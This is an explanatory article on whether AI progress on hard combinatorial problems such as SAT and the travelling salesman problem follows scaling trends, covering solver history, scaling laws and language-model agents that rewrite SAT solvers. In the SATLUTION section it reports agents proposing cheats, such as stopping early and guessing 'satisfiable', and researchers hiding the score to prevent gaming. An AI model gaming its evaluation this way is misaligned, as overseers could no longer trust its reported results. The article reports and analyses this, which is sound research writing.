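# Does AI progress on hard combinatorial problems follow ordinary scaling trends?

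## What makes a problem combinatorially hard, and what shapes progress can take

Solving a combinatorial problem means finding one arrangement, such as a setting of switches, an order of stops, or a pattern of links between points, out of a finite but enormous number. A computer could in principle try every arrangement and keep the best, but there are far too many to try. Such problems come up when engineers verify chips or draw up timetables, and when mathematicians look for an object with some extreme property.

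Many abilities of AI systems have improved smoothly as developers used more computing power ("compute"), and forecasters often extend those curves. This may not work for combinatorial problems. Complexity theory gives reasons to suspect that some of them are hard for every method, and a mathematical record can stand for decades. Settling the question requires some idea of what "hard" means and what would count as a smooth curve, a jump or a limit.

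### Formulas, tours and constructions

The satisfiability problem, SAT for short, starts from a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and asks whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Take three variables and four clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

Each clause joins three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation), which makes this formula an instance of 3-SAT. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments; the first forbids setting all three variables to false. Four assignments satisfy the formula, including the one with a true and b and c false. Adding the other four clauses possible on these three variables would rule out those assignments too. Three variables can be checked by hand, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, and a clause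 that mentions only three variables rules out just one eighth of them.

In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a list of cities and the task is to find the shortest round trip through all of them. Twenty-two cities allow about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ different tours, and a computer checking a billion tours a second would need about 800 years to try them all. Calculations like this lie behind the claim, once printed in the Washington Post, that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. William Cook, Keld Helsgaun and two colleagues quote that claim in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, but they solved a far larger problem without trying every tour. In December 2024 they found a tour of all 81,998 bars, and by March 2025 they had proved that no other order of the stops would save even one second of estimated walking time. The number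 of possible tours of the bars is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. A number that large rules out trying every tour, but it is little help in predicting how well other methods will work.

In mathematics, a construction is an explicit object whose existence proves a bound. One example concerns how large a party must be before it always contains three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers. If five people sit round a table and each knows only their two neighbours, no such trio exists, as anyone can confirm by checking the ten possible trios. The answer is therefore more than five, and it is known to be six. The number of possible patterns of acquaintance grows quickly with the size of the party. Forty guests form 780 pairs, which gives 2⁷⁸⁰ patterns. The best construction found so far is the record, and nobody knows whether a better one exists until someone proves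 a matching bound in the opposite direction.

### Easy to check, hard to find

Checking a proposed answer to these problems is much easier than finding one. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* gives the example of planning a trip on a budget. Anyone can check that an itinerary fits the budget by adding up the fares, but finding one that does may mean searching through a vast number of routes. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the example of a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300.

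NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds every such power. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

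A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for them all. Proofs of NP-hardness translate one problem into another. For example, map colouring can be turned into SAT by using a variable for each statement of the form "this country is red" and clauses requiring every country to have a colour and every pair of neighbours to differ. Any satisfying assignment then gives a valid colouring. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT can encode every problem in NP in this way, and in 1972 Richard Karp showed that the clique problem, map colouring with three colours and the travelling salesman problem are also NP-hard. Tens of thousands of others have followed. The P versus NP question remains open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that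 he believes P and NP differ and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

An evaluator, a program that scores proposed solutions automatically, can measure a tour's length instantly but can't determine whether a shorter tour exists. This limit matters for AI because finding a good solution and proving it the best can progress at quite different speeds. In the Korean case, Helsgaun had the winning tour one day after receiving the data, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. Proving that it was the shortest took about two more months. The team first relaxed the problem by letting the salesman travel fractions of a road, so that the relaxed optimum could never exceed the length of a real tour. They then added constraints to raise this lower bound, and split the problem into cases wherever the bound stalled, until it met the length of Helsgaun's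 tour. The whole project used roughly 44 years of processor time.

### Worst cases, typical cases and near misses

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, the hardest instance of each size. For 3-SAT, the best worst-case guarantee before October 2026 was about 1.307ⁿ steps for n variables. It comes from PPSZ, an algorithm named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. PPSZ goes through the variables in random order. If a small group of clauses already forces a variable's value, PPSZ sets that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. A run succeeds if every toss comes out right, so each forced variable doubles the chance of success. The classical analysis shows that in a formula with a single solution, each variable has at least about a 61 per cent chance of being forced. That leaves about 0.386n tosses, so the number of runs needed is about 2 to the power 0.386n, or 1.307ⁿ.

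That base hardly changed for fifteen years. Hertli's *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (2011) extended the guarantee from formulas with one solution to all formulas, rounding the base up to 1.308. In July 2026, Jiang and Cai's *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* lowered the bound for the original algorithm from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578. The algorithm is unchanged and runs no faster; the paper only proves a slightly tighter bound on its running time.

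Typical instances can be far easier than the worst. In random 3-SAT formulas, for example, difficulty depends on the number of clauses per variable. As that number rises past about 4.3, the formulas switch from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT* treats the narrow region around this switch as the place to look for hard test problems, since formulas well away from it are usually much easier. *The random K-satisfiability problem* puts the threshold at 4.26. Industrial instances are not random, and solvers exploit structure in them that nobody fully understands. Moshe Vardi, as editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, asked for a theory that would explain "both the difficulty and the easiness" of SAT.

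Solvers can also settle for less than the optimum. The usual measure is the optimality gap, the percentage by which a solution is worse than the best possible or best known one. The Waterloo researchers have a tour of 1,331,906,450 stars that is, by the university's calculation, at most 0.38 per cent longer than the shortest. If the distances obey only the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct way, guaranteeing a tour within a factor of 123/122 of the shortest, or about 0.8 per cent, is NP-hard. The best guarantee from a polynomial-time algorithm stood at 50 per cent for four decades, until *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020) lowered it by a minute amount.

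The star tour beats the 0.8 per cent limit without contradicting it, because the limit applies to algorithms that must handle every possible table of distances. Stars in ordinary space are an easier special case, for which fast algorithms can get as close to the optimum as one likes. Hardness results limit general methods and don't show that any particular instance is hard, though they are easily misread that way.

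### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from some quantity such as compute, model size or the amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A / Cᵅ

where L is the model's error (its "loss"), C is the compute or other input, L∞ is a floor that the error approaches, and α sets how fast it gets there. Subtract the floor, plot both quantities on logarithmic axes, and the curve becomes a straight line.

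The best-known example of a scaling trend comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of widely different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicted the next piece of text. When model size and the amount of data were chosen to suit the compute available, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times cut it by about 29 per cent. These gains were small but regular enough that a developer could forecast the next model's loss before paying to train it.

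A scaling law summarizes measurements and can fail outside the range measured. The 2020 formula let the loss fall toward zero, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before then. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) added a constant for the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues had also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann fit drew on more than 400 models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that the formula and its coefficients can change with the architecture and the range of sizes.

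### Smooth, step-like and capped progress

Progress is smooth if extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted it. One can test this by fitting the trend to data up to some date, forecasting later results with a margin of error, and checking whether they fall within it. The forecast must be made before looking at the later results, because almost any set of points looks smooth if the curve is chosen afterwards.

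*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by two units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. It has grown by a hundred years' worth in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything above ten years as substantial and above a hundred as large. A stall followed by catching up does not qualify. If nothing happens for a century and then the century's expected progress comes all at once, the quantity has only returned to its earlier trend. The earlier trend does not have to be flat for a jump to count as a discontinuity. Step-like progress is the narrower case in which a long flat stretch is followed by a jump well above the earlier trend.

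This measure is misleading when the earlier trend is almost flat. At the pace of recent improvements to the PPSZ bound, a drop in the base from 1.307 to 1.300 would count as hundreds of thousands of years of progress, mostly because that pace is so slow. In such cases, the size of the jump in its original units is more informative.

A claim that progress is capped needs a theorem. Some caps are absolute, so no AI system will ever find a shorter tour than the Korean one on the same table of walking times. Others depend on an unproved hypothesis, as the 123/122 limit depends on P ≠ NP. The floor in a language-model scaling law is weaker evidence than either, because it is estimated by fitting a curve. A plateau in the record is the weakest evidence. In July 2026, Jiang and Cai wrote that no one believed 3-SAT could be solved in less than exponential time, and the base of the exponential had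 barely changed in fifteen years, which seemed to support that belief. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned the belief into a precise conjecture, was refuted three months later.

### The choice of axes

Each of these tests requires first choosing two axes. The horizontal axis may be calendar time, training compute, test-time compute (the compute a system uses while working on a problem) or instance size. The vertical axis may be the number of instances solved, the optimality gap, the value of a record or the largest size solved. The travelling salesman problem shows how much these choices matter.

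One measure of progress on the travelling salesman problem is the size of the largest instance solved to date. The University of Waterloo lists records of 49 cities in 1954, 67 in 1975, 120 in 1977, 2,392 in 1987 and 85,900 in 2006. By the AI Impacts method, the 1977 record was about 37 years ahead of the earlier trend, assuming that trend was exponential. From then until 2006 the record grew by roughly 25 per cent a year, though unevenly. At that rate, it would have passed six million cities by 2025. The largest star tour marked as optimal in Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* has 119,614 stars. Progress by this measure was slow until 1975, fast from then until 2006, and nearly flat since, although no theorem rules out solving larger instances.

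The effort behind each solution tells a different story. These are the road-map instances that Cook's group has solved since 2016:

| Instance | Year solved | Subproblems searched | Processor time (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
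| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean instance is the largest of the five and needed by far the smallest search. Cook's group had switched to a slower, more careful way of splitting the problem, but says it cannot rule out that this instance was a lucky one. Either way, the computation needed for a solution fell steeply during years when the record for instance size barely rose.

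The same ambiguity appears in an idealized calculation. Suppose that solving a formula with n variables takes exactly 1.307ⁿ steps. Multiplying the compute by k then adds log k / log 1.307 variables to the largest solvable formula. A thousandfold increase adds about 26, whether the solver could previously handle 50 variables or 500. If the algorithm took n³ steps instead, the same increase would make the largest solvable formula ten times as big. In the exponential case, a laboratory that doubles its compute every year gains about 2.6 variables a year. Its progress looks smooth to someone who plots variables against years, because the line is straight, but may well look capped to someone who plots them against money spent, because the curve is nearly flat.

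Chess programs have followed much the same pattern. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected data on programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo rating scale. Part of the reason is that the number of positions to evaluate grows exponentially with search depth. If every position offers ten moves, searching four moves deep takes 10,000 evaluations and searching six deep takes a million.

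A better algorithm can lower the base of the exponential, which extends a solver's reach in a way that is hard to match with compute. With a budget of 10²⁰ steps, a solver can handle about 172 variables if the base is 1.307 and about 253 if it is 1.2. Reaching 253 variables with the higher base would take more than a billion times as much compute. The choice of test set can also produce a jump without any new idea. If every formula in a benchmark has 200 variables, the hypothetical solver with a base of 1.307 scores zero until its budget reaches about 1.8 × 10²³ steps, then goes straight to 100 per cent. If the sizes are instead spread evenly from 100 to 300 variables, the same solver's success rate climbs by the same small amount with every doubling of its budget.

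## Three decades of SAT solvers, and the AI agents now rewriting them

The progress of SAT solvers is unusually well documented. Researchers have held competitions between them since 1992, and because the old programs survive, anyone can run a winner from 2005 and a winner from 2022 on the same formulas and machine. Since 2024, language models have been changing these programs, first a few functions at a time and then across the whole program. The earlier results show how much solvers improved in an ordinary year when people wrote them, which is the natural baseline for measuring what the models have added.

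### How a modern solver works

Nearly every competitive solver uses conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. It guesses values for variables, works out what follows, and turns each dead end into a new clause that rules out similar dead ends. Suppose a large formula contains these three clauses among many others:

(not a or b) and (not b or not c or d) and (not c or not d)

The solver begins with a decision, or guess, such as setting a to true. The first clause then holds only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. Working out forced values this way is called propagation, and it takes up most of a solver's running time. Next the solver guesses a value for p, a variable that occurs elsewhere in the formula, and then guesses that c is true. With b and c both true, the second clause forces d to be true and the third forces d to be false, which is a conflict.

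A simple backtracking solver would just undo the guess about c. A CDCL solver first traces the conflict to its causes, which here are b and c, not p. It then adds the clause (not b or not c) to the formula. This is safe because the new clause follows from the second and third clauses. It excludes a quarter of all possible assignments, including many that the search would otherwise have reached much later. The solver goes back to the point before it guessed p, where b was already true, and the new clause forces c to be false.

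Every so often the solver restarts, dropping its guesses but keeping the learned clauses, and begins with the variables that figured in recent conflicts. If it assigns every variable without a conflict, the formula is satisfiable. If a conflict occurs when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution, and the sequence of learned clauses forms a proof that a separate program can check.

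The programmer must decide how this loop picks which variable to guess, when to restart, and which learned clauses to throw away before they fill the memory. Much of the progress since 2001 has come from such rules of thumb, or heuristics, but they can't remove every obstacle. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that parity constraints, which require an odd (or even) number of variables to be true, can force CDCL into exponentially long proofs, although the elimination method taught for linear equations handles them in polynomial time. This hardness cap is proved, but it applies to CDCL and not to SAT solving as a whole.

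### What people achieved in thirty years

Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, count three competitions in the 1990s and 17 since 2002, plus a few smaller events. In 2025 the main track gave each solver 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. A solver must back every answer with a satisfying assignment or a checkable proof, and a wrong answer disqualifies it.

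The ranking uses PAR-2, the average time per formula, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. The 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 327 of 400 formulas and scored 2,265 seconds. Its 73 failures, at 10,000 seconds each, contributed 1,825 seconds to that average, and the formulas it solved took about 540 seconds each. The runner-up, Kissat-public, solved 321 and scored 2,423. Nearly all of the gap comes from the winner solving six more formulas, so PAR-2 mostly measures how many formulas a solver finishes, and speed has a smaller effect.

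Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which AI Impacts excerpts in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), put the gains in recent SAT competitions at 5–15 per cent a year, depending on the type of problem. Across the fields Grace examined, improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years. The SAT average combined large gains on some problems with small gains on others. Surveys that chose their test problems after the fact showed much faster progress, presumably because people remember the problems that solvers became able to solve.

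The best direct evidence comes from reruns. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, patched old competition winners and other historic solvers until they would run on current systems, then timed them all on identical hardware. They were answering a complaint, which they attribute to two prominent figures in the field, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough "in close to two decades". These are the numbers of formulas that some of the solvers finished:

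| Solver and year | 2022 competition (400 formulas) | 2023 competition (400 formulas) | Anniversary collection (5,355 formulas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limmat, 2002 | 49 | 79 | 1,409 |
| SatELite, 2005 | 148 | 110 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 190 | 141 | 3,027 |
| Glucose, 2011 | 191 | 165 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling, 2014 | 205 | 176 | 3,470 |
| Maple, 2017 | 237 | 193 | 3,636 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 276 | 220 | 3,886 |
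| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 284 | 223 | 3,953 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 281 | 232 | 3,930 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 272 | 285 | 3,906 |

On the 2022 formulas, the 2021 winner solved 93 more than the 2011 winner, a gain of a little over nine a year. The gains were uneven, since the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all solved 237, and then Kissat added 31 in 2020 alone. Progress looks smooth over the decade but can look stalled or sudden over three years.

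Most of the jump in the 2023 column comes from that year's test set. SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 53 more of the 2023 formulas than the previous winner, a gain equal to several years' progress, but it solved nine fewer of the 2022 formulas and fell slightly behind on the large anniversary collection. CaDiCaL, a solver from 2019, already solved 256 of the 2023 formulas. Competitors submit many of the test formulas themselves, and Biere and colleagues suggest that several teams had submitted formulas that suited the same new technique.

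An old test set, used alone, can create the opposite illusion, that progress has stopped. In *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran competition winners on the 100 formulas of the 2002 competition. The winners from 2019 through 2022 each solved exactly 80.

The reruns hold the hardware fixed, so they measure only the gains from software. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared the contributions of hardware and software by running twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better machines.

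Solvers for mixed-integer programming have improved faster. These problems involve minimizing a cost under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline assigns aircraft to routes. Grace found that some of the algorithms had roughly doubled in speed each year, measured on modern instances and hardware. Over ten years, doubling annually multiplies speed by about 1,000, whereas improving by 5–15 per cent a year multiplies it by between 1.6 and 4. Grace also warned that mixed-integer programming had attracted attention because of its speed gains, and that progress on other optimization problems was less consistent. SAT and mixed-integer programming are both NP-hard, so forecasters can infer very little about the annual rate of improvement from worst-case hardness alone.

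### From tuning heuristics to rewriting whole programs

The first attempts to improve solvers with language models let the models change only parts of a solver. In *AutoSAT* (2026), a project that began in 2024, Sun, Ye and colleagues considered it impractical to have a language model write a complete CDCL solver. Instead, they had it rewrite selected heuristics in EasySAT, a simple existing solver, and kept the versions that ran faster. The result beat MiniSat, a classic solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and the much stronger Kissat on four. That is a fair result for a modified simple solver, but it did not advance the state of the art.

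*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which agents edit entire SAT solvers, spanning hundreds of files and tens of thousands of lines of C and C++. It was inspired by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving much shorter programs. The agents started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition and worked in rounds. In each round, one Claude model read the code and the latest results and wrote a plan, and another edited the source files and fixed any compilation errors. The new version then had to solve 115 easy formulas without crashing or giving a wrong answer, followed by a larger set with known answers, on which separate programs checked every assignment and every proof. If it passed, it ran on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, spread over 800 processor nodes. This took about an hour,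 and the results went back to the planning model.

The researchers also wrote a rulebook, which the agents extended after each new kind of failure. In a 20-round trial without the researchers' rules, seven rounds failed and another eight produced much worse solvers. Some of the agents' ideas amounted to cheating, such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable. Yu and colleagues also withheld the PAR-2 score until after round 33 because they feared the agents would find odd ways to improve the score without improving the solver.

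The main run lasted 70 rounds. If every round used the full cluster for an hour, testing took 56,000 node-hours, or more than six years on a single node, excluding the cost of the language models. The score on the 2024 formulas improved quickly in the first five to ten rounds, as the agents combined the strengths of the five starting solvers, and more slowly after that. At about round 50, the evolved solver overtook the 2025 competition winner on those formulas. The curve is smooth with diminishing returns, as one would expect from a search that keeps small improvements and discards failures.

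The most important test used the 2025 formulas, which had played no part in the 70 rounds. The three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them. On the same machines, the competition's winner solved 334 and its runner-up 331. SATLUTION did not take part in the competition. Yu and colleagues ran all the solvers afterwards on their own hardware, which was somewhat faster than the official cluster. The winner solved seven more formulas from the change of hardware alone, about half the 13-formula gap between it and the best SATLUTION solver.

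### How many human years is that?

At the human rate of roughly nine formulas a year, a lead of 13 is about 1.4 years of progress. Three of the twelve annual changes between 2011 and 2023 were larger. The agents also started from the 2024 solvers, so they first had to match whatever the 2025 entrants had gained. If that gain counts as one more ordinary year, SATLUTION made perhaps two and a half years of progress. This estimate is rough because the 2025 formulas were easier for the leading solvers than the 2022 ones, so one more solved formula may not represent the same progress on both sets. It does suggest that the gain was larger than an ordinary year's but no larger than those of the better years on record.

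The baseline is not purely human either. Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winner as human-designed, but according to Green and colleagues, its developers used language models to optimize existing code. That solver won the main track by six formulas over Kissat-public. Kissat-public may better represent unassisted work, and SATLUTION solved 16 more formulas than it did.

The agents may have tuned their solvers to familiar kinds of formula, because their training and test sets both drew on the anniversary collection. Of the 400 formulas in the 2025 competition, 184 were new that year, 116 were older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 came from that collection. Heule, Iser and colleagues' *SAT Competition 2024* (2024) lists another random 100 from the collection in the set that SATLUTION trained on. But two independent random draws of 100 from the collection's 5,355 formulas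 would share only about two, so direct overlap can't explain a lead of 13. Familiarity with the kinds of formula might explain part of it, though human competitors also prepare on last year's formulas and have the same advantage.

Selection is more likely to have inflated the solvers' lead. If Yu and colleagues chose their three solvers after seeing the 2025 results, some of that lead is luck, though probably not most of it, because all three beat the winner by at least ten formulas.

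The other common objection is that the agents borrow from existing solvers. When the user chaisan presented *Autoresearch for SAT Solvers*, an agent that improves solvers for a related optimization problem, one commenter suggested that it had picked up techniques from solvers outside the competition it was measured against. Another thought it might have seen later versions of the same solvers in its training data. The developer agreed that the 2024 solvers were probably in the training data, but pointed to instances where the agent had found better solutions than any on record.

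The published evidence mostly supports the objection, in that the agents recombine known ideas. SATLUTION's solvers use symmetry breaking, which one of the five starting solvers already had, along with more compact data structures and "bandit" methods that shift effort towards whichever heuristic has been working lately. Yu and colleagues could not say how much each change contributed, because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of entangled code. Human competitors also borrow constantly. The University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* notes that the solvers trailing the new Kissat that year were descendants of earlier versions of Kissat. The measured gain still counts, since borrowing does not make a solver slower, but the borrowing is a reason not to treat that gain as evidence that agents can invent a method as important as CDCL.

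### The 2026 competition and solvers built from scratch

By 2026 the organizers had decided to keep the two kinds of entrant apart. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets up separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with their own awards, and bars them from the regular prizes. The regular main-track prize went to satsuma-iter+kissat, which pairs Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool and, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), solved 276 formulas. (The set of formulas was new, so the lower number doesn't mean that solvers got worse.)

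AI-written solvers entered the 2026 competition, and Green and colleagues report that one they had assembled from more than a hundred agent-written solvers won the "SAT track". In the 2025 results, "SAT track" meant the ranking on satisfiable formulas alone, and under the 2026 rules the solver may have beaten only other AI solvers. The win is good evidence that agent-written solvers are competitive on satisfiable formulas, but weak evidence that they have overtaken human-written solvers overall.

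To build the parts of that solver, Green and colleagues had a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. The families came from the Global Benchmark Database, the SAT community's collection of 31,809 formulas from two decades of competitions, which was already divided by origin. The agent saw 80 per cent of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested each solver on the other 20 per cent. Each run was limited to two hours of working time and cost $37 on average.

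On the withheld formulas, the specialists' PAR-2 scores, including the time to check answers, were on average about five times better than those of the best general solver for each family, chosen from the four latest competition winners. The specialists won on 121 of the 189 families, and on one family of parity formulas the ratio between the scores was about 323,000. The typical specialist recovers the original problem from the clauses and solves that. For example, one detects that a formula is about placing rooks on a chessboard, then counts to show that there are more rooks than rows. CDCL can take hours on such a formula.

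A fivefold gain is far outside Grace's 5–15 per cent a year, but the two figures measure different things. Each specialist solver is of little use outside its own family of problems, and most don't attempt other problems. Green and colleagues examined 567 of the programs and found no new algorithms, only well-chosen and efficiently coded techniques from the SAT literature. Specialist solvers have become cheaper to write. A team of experts could always have written one for rook problems, but nobody had a reason to pay for it.

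The withheld formulas also give a cleaner test of overfitting than SATLUTION does. The median specialist did almost exactly as well on formulas the agent had never seen as on those it had. But in one family, the withheld part included the only formula with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, and the specialist did 10,000 times worse than the general solver on that family. In another, the specialist found answers quickly but wrote proofs so slow to check that a ratio of 917 in its favour turned into a loss. When the researchers put specialists into five real systems, such as chip-design and software-verification tools, only two beat the tools' own methods on new tasks.

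Longer runs produced faster solvers, up to a point. The first version an agent submitted took an average of 28 minutes and about $11, and scored 1.7 times better than the general solvers. Full runs cost $37 and scored 4.4 times better, a figure averaged over all runs rather than only the best run for each family. The kind of formula mattered more than the money spent, though. The agent usually found a family's hidden structure early if there was any to exploit, and further work did not help much if there wasn't.

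Agents have also written solvers from scratch for SMT, an extension of SAT to formulas that involve arithmetic and other theories. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes one with no human-written code that, on a single theory, solves nearly as many benchmarks as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes another that, after about a month of work and a thousand revisions by the agent, solves more linear-arithmetic problems than the default versions of two established solvers. Its developers checked the code for copying and found only boilerplate overlap with existing solvers, though they could not rule out influence from the training data. In 2024 the AutoSAT team thought a language model could not write a complete solver. Agents' ability to write solvers has grown abruptly, while the general-purpose solvers they produce have improved at closer to the old pace.

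Competition scores say little about what happens as formulas grow, and here the evidence is thinner. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, had agents redesign an unusual 3-SAT solver that simulates a physical system settling into a satisfying assignment. They tested it on random formulas with a solution planted in advance. These are the median numbers of simulation steps:

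| Variables | Original solver, tuned | Agents' design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 |
| 1,810 | 3,097,000 | 125,000 |
| 2,560 | more than 25,000,000 | 655,000 |

The agents' advantage grows with size, from a factor of about 19 to more than 38, which suggests that they improved how the solver scales and not just the efficiency of each step. Zhang and colleagues fitted a power law to the new design, with steps growing as the number of variables to the power 1.46. But the power is nearly 5 between the last two rows and 3.7 between the two before them. The curve is bending upwards, as it would if growth were exponential, and a forecast of steps from the fitted law would have been far too low. The search was also unpredictable. In two runs with identical settings, one produced a solver that handled 2,560 variables and the other stopped at 640.

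## Neural networks and language models that solve instances directly

When a language model rewrites a SAT solver, the solver still does the searching. Researchers have also trained neural networks to output the answer itself, such as a tour, a set of nodes or a true-or-false value for each variable. Unlike solver competitions, this lets them measure how a fixed model's error grows as the instances get larger.

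### How a network builds a tour

Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025), in *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, made this measurement for the travelling salesman problem, with cities scattered at random in a square of side 1. Their network is a transformer, the design behind language models. It takes the coordinates of all the cities and gives each unvisited city a probability of coming next. The program draws one city from those probabilities, adds it to the tour, and runs the network again until no city is left, much as a language model produces text one word at a time. Only unvisited cities can be drawn, so the result is always a valid tour.

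Weissman and colleagues trained some networks by imitation. An exact solver called Concorde supplied 12.8 million optimal tours for each number of cities, and training raised the probability of whichever city the optimal tour visited next. They trained other networks by reinforcement learning, without example solutions. These networks generated whole tours, and training raised the probability of choices that led to short tours and lowered the probability of choices that led to long ones.

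The measure of error is excess length, the average length of the network's tours minus the average length of the optimal ones. Concorde's tours are truly optimal, so the floor of the curve is known to be zero, whereas a language model's floor is only an estimate. These are the fits for excess length, s:

| What varied | Fitted form | Exponent α, reinforcement | Exponent α, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
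| Network size N, at 20 cities | s = (k/N)ᵅ | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Training compute C, at 20 cities | s = (k/C)ᵅ | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Number of cities n, at fixed network size | s = ((n − 4.99)/k)ᵅ | 1.86 | 1.69 |

A larger exponent is better in the first two rows. Ten times the compute cut the excess length by about 64 per cent with reinforcement learning and 72 per cent with imitation learning. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, it cut language-model loss by 11 per cent, although their formula did not subtract a minimum achievable loss.

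The third row bears most directly on hardness. By the reinforcement fit, going from 20 cities to 40 multiplies the excess length by almost five, from about 0.2 per cent of the optimal tour to 0.8 per cent, while the number of possible tours goes from about 6 × 10¹⁶ to 10⁴⁶. Over the range tested, the error grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of cities, but the number of tours grows faster than any exponential. Near-optimal tours of points in a plane are easy to find by other means too, so this doesn't show that neural networks escape NP-hardness. Excess length also doesn't measure how often the network finds the optimal tour.

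The fitted curve cannot hold indefinitely. The excess length of a random tour grows only in proportion to the number of cities, so if the curve held, the network would do worse than chance beyond about 40,000 cities. The largest reinforcement run, at 50 cities, took 24 days on one GPU and already came out well above the curve. Weissman and colleagues left it out of the fit, along with other runs that missed the trend, because they judged that these networks had not finished learning. The networks' learning curves support that explanation, but the fit still uses only runs that already followed the trend. There was also only one run per size, and refitting with a single run left out gives a reinforcement exponent between 1.81 and 2.22, depending on the run.

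Adding spatial dimensions makes the input longer but leaves the number of tours unchanged. The excess length s levels off as the number of dimensions d grows, following s = β − k/ψᵈ. The ceiling β is 0.053 for 10 cities and 0.209 for 20. Some levelling off is unsurprising, because even a random tour's excess length approaches a constant as d grows.

Weissman and colleagues also ran the same instances through 2-opt, a local search from the 1950s that involves no learning. It starts from a random tour, removes two links, reconnects the pieces the other way round if that shortens the tour, and stops when no such exchange helps. As dimensions increase, 2-opt's excess length levels off at 0.057 for 10 cities, close to the network's 0.053. As cities increase, it grows almost linearly, unlike the network's. But when the search is limited to a fixed number of exchanges, the excess follows a power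 law like the network's, with an exponent that rises from 1.27 for five exchanges to 2.09 for 25. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and Weissman and colleagues do not claim that the network runs a local search internally. A simpler explanation is that excess length grows in roughly this way for any method with a fixed amount of computation per tour.

### The precedent from Hex

The idea of one law for both compute and problem size goes back to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the game Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on every board, so Jones could vary the difficulty by changing only the board size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a self-play method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and rated them against a program that plays perfectly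 at those sizes.

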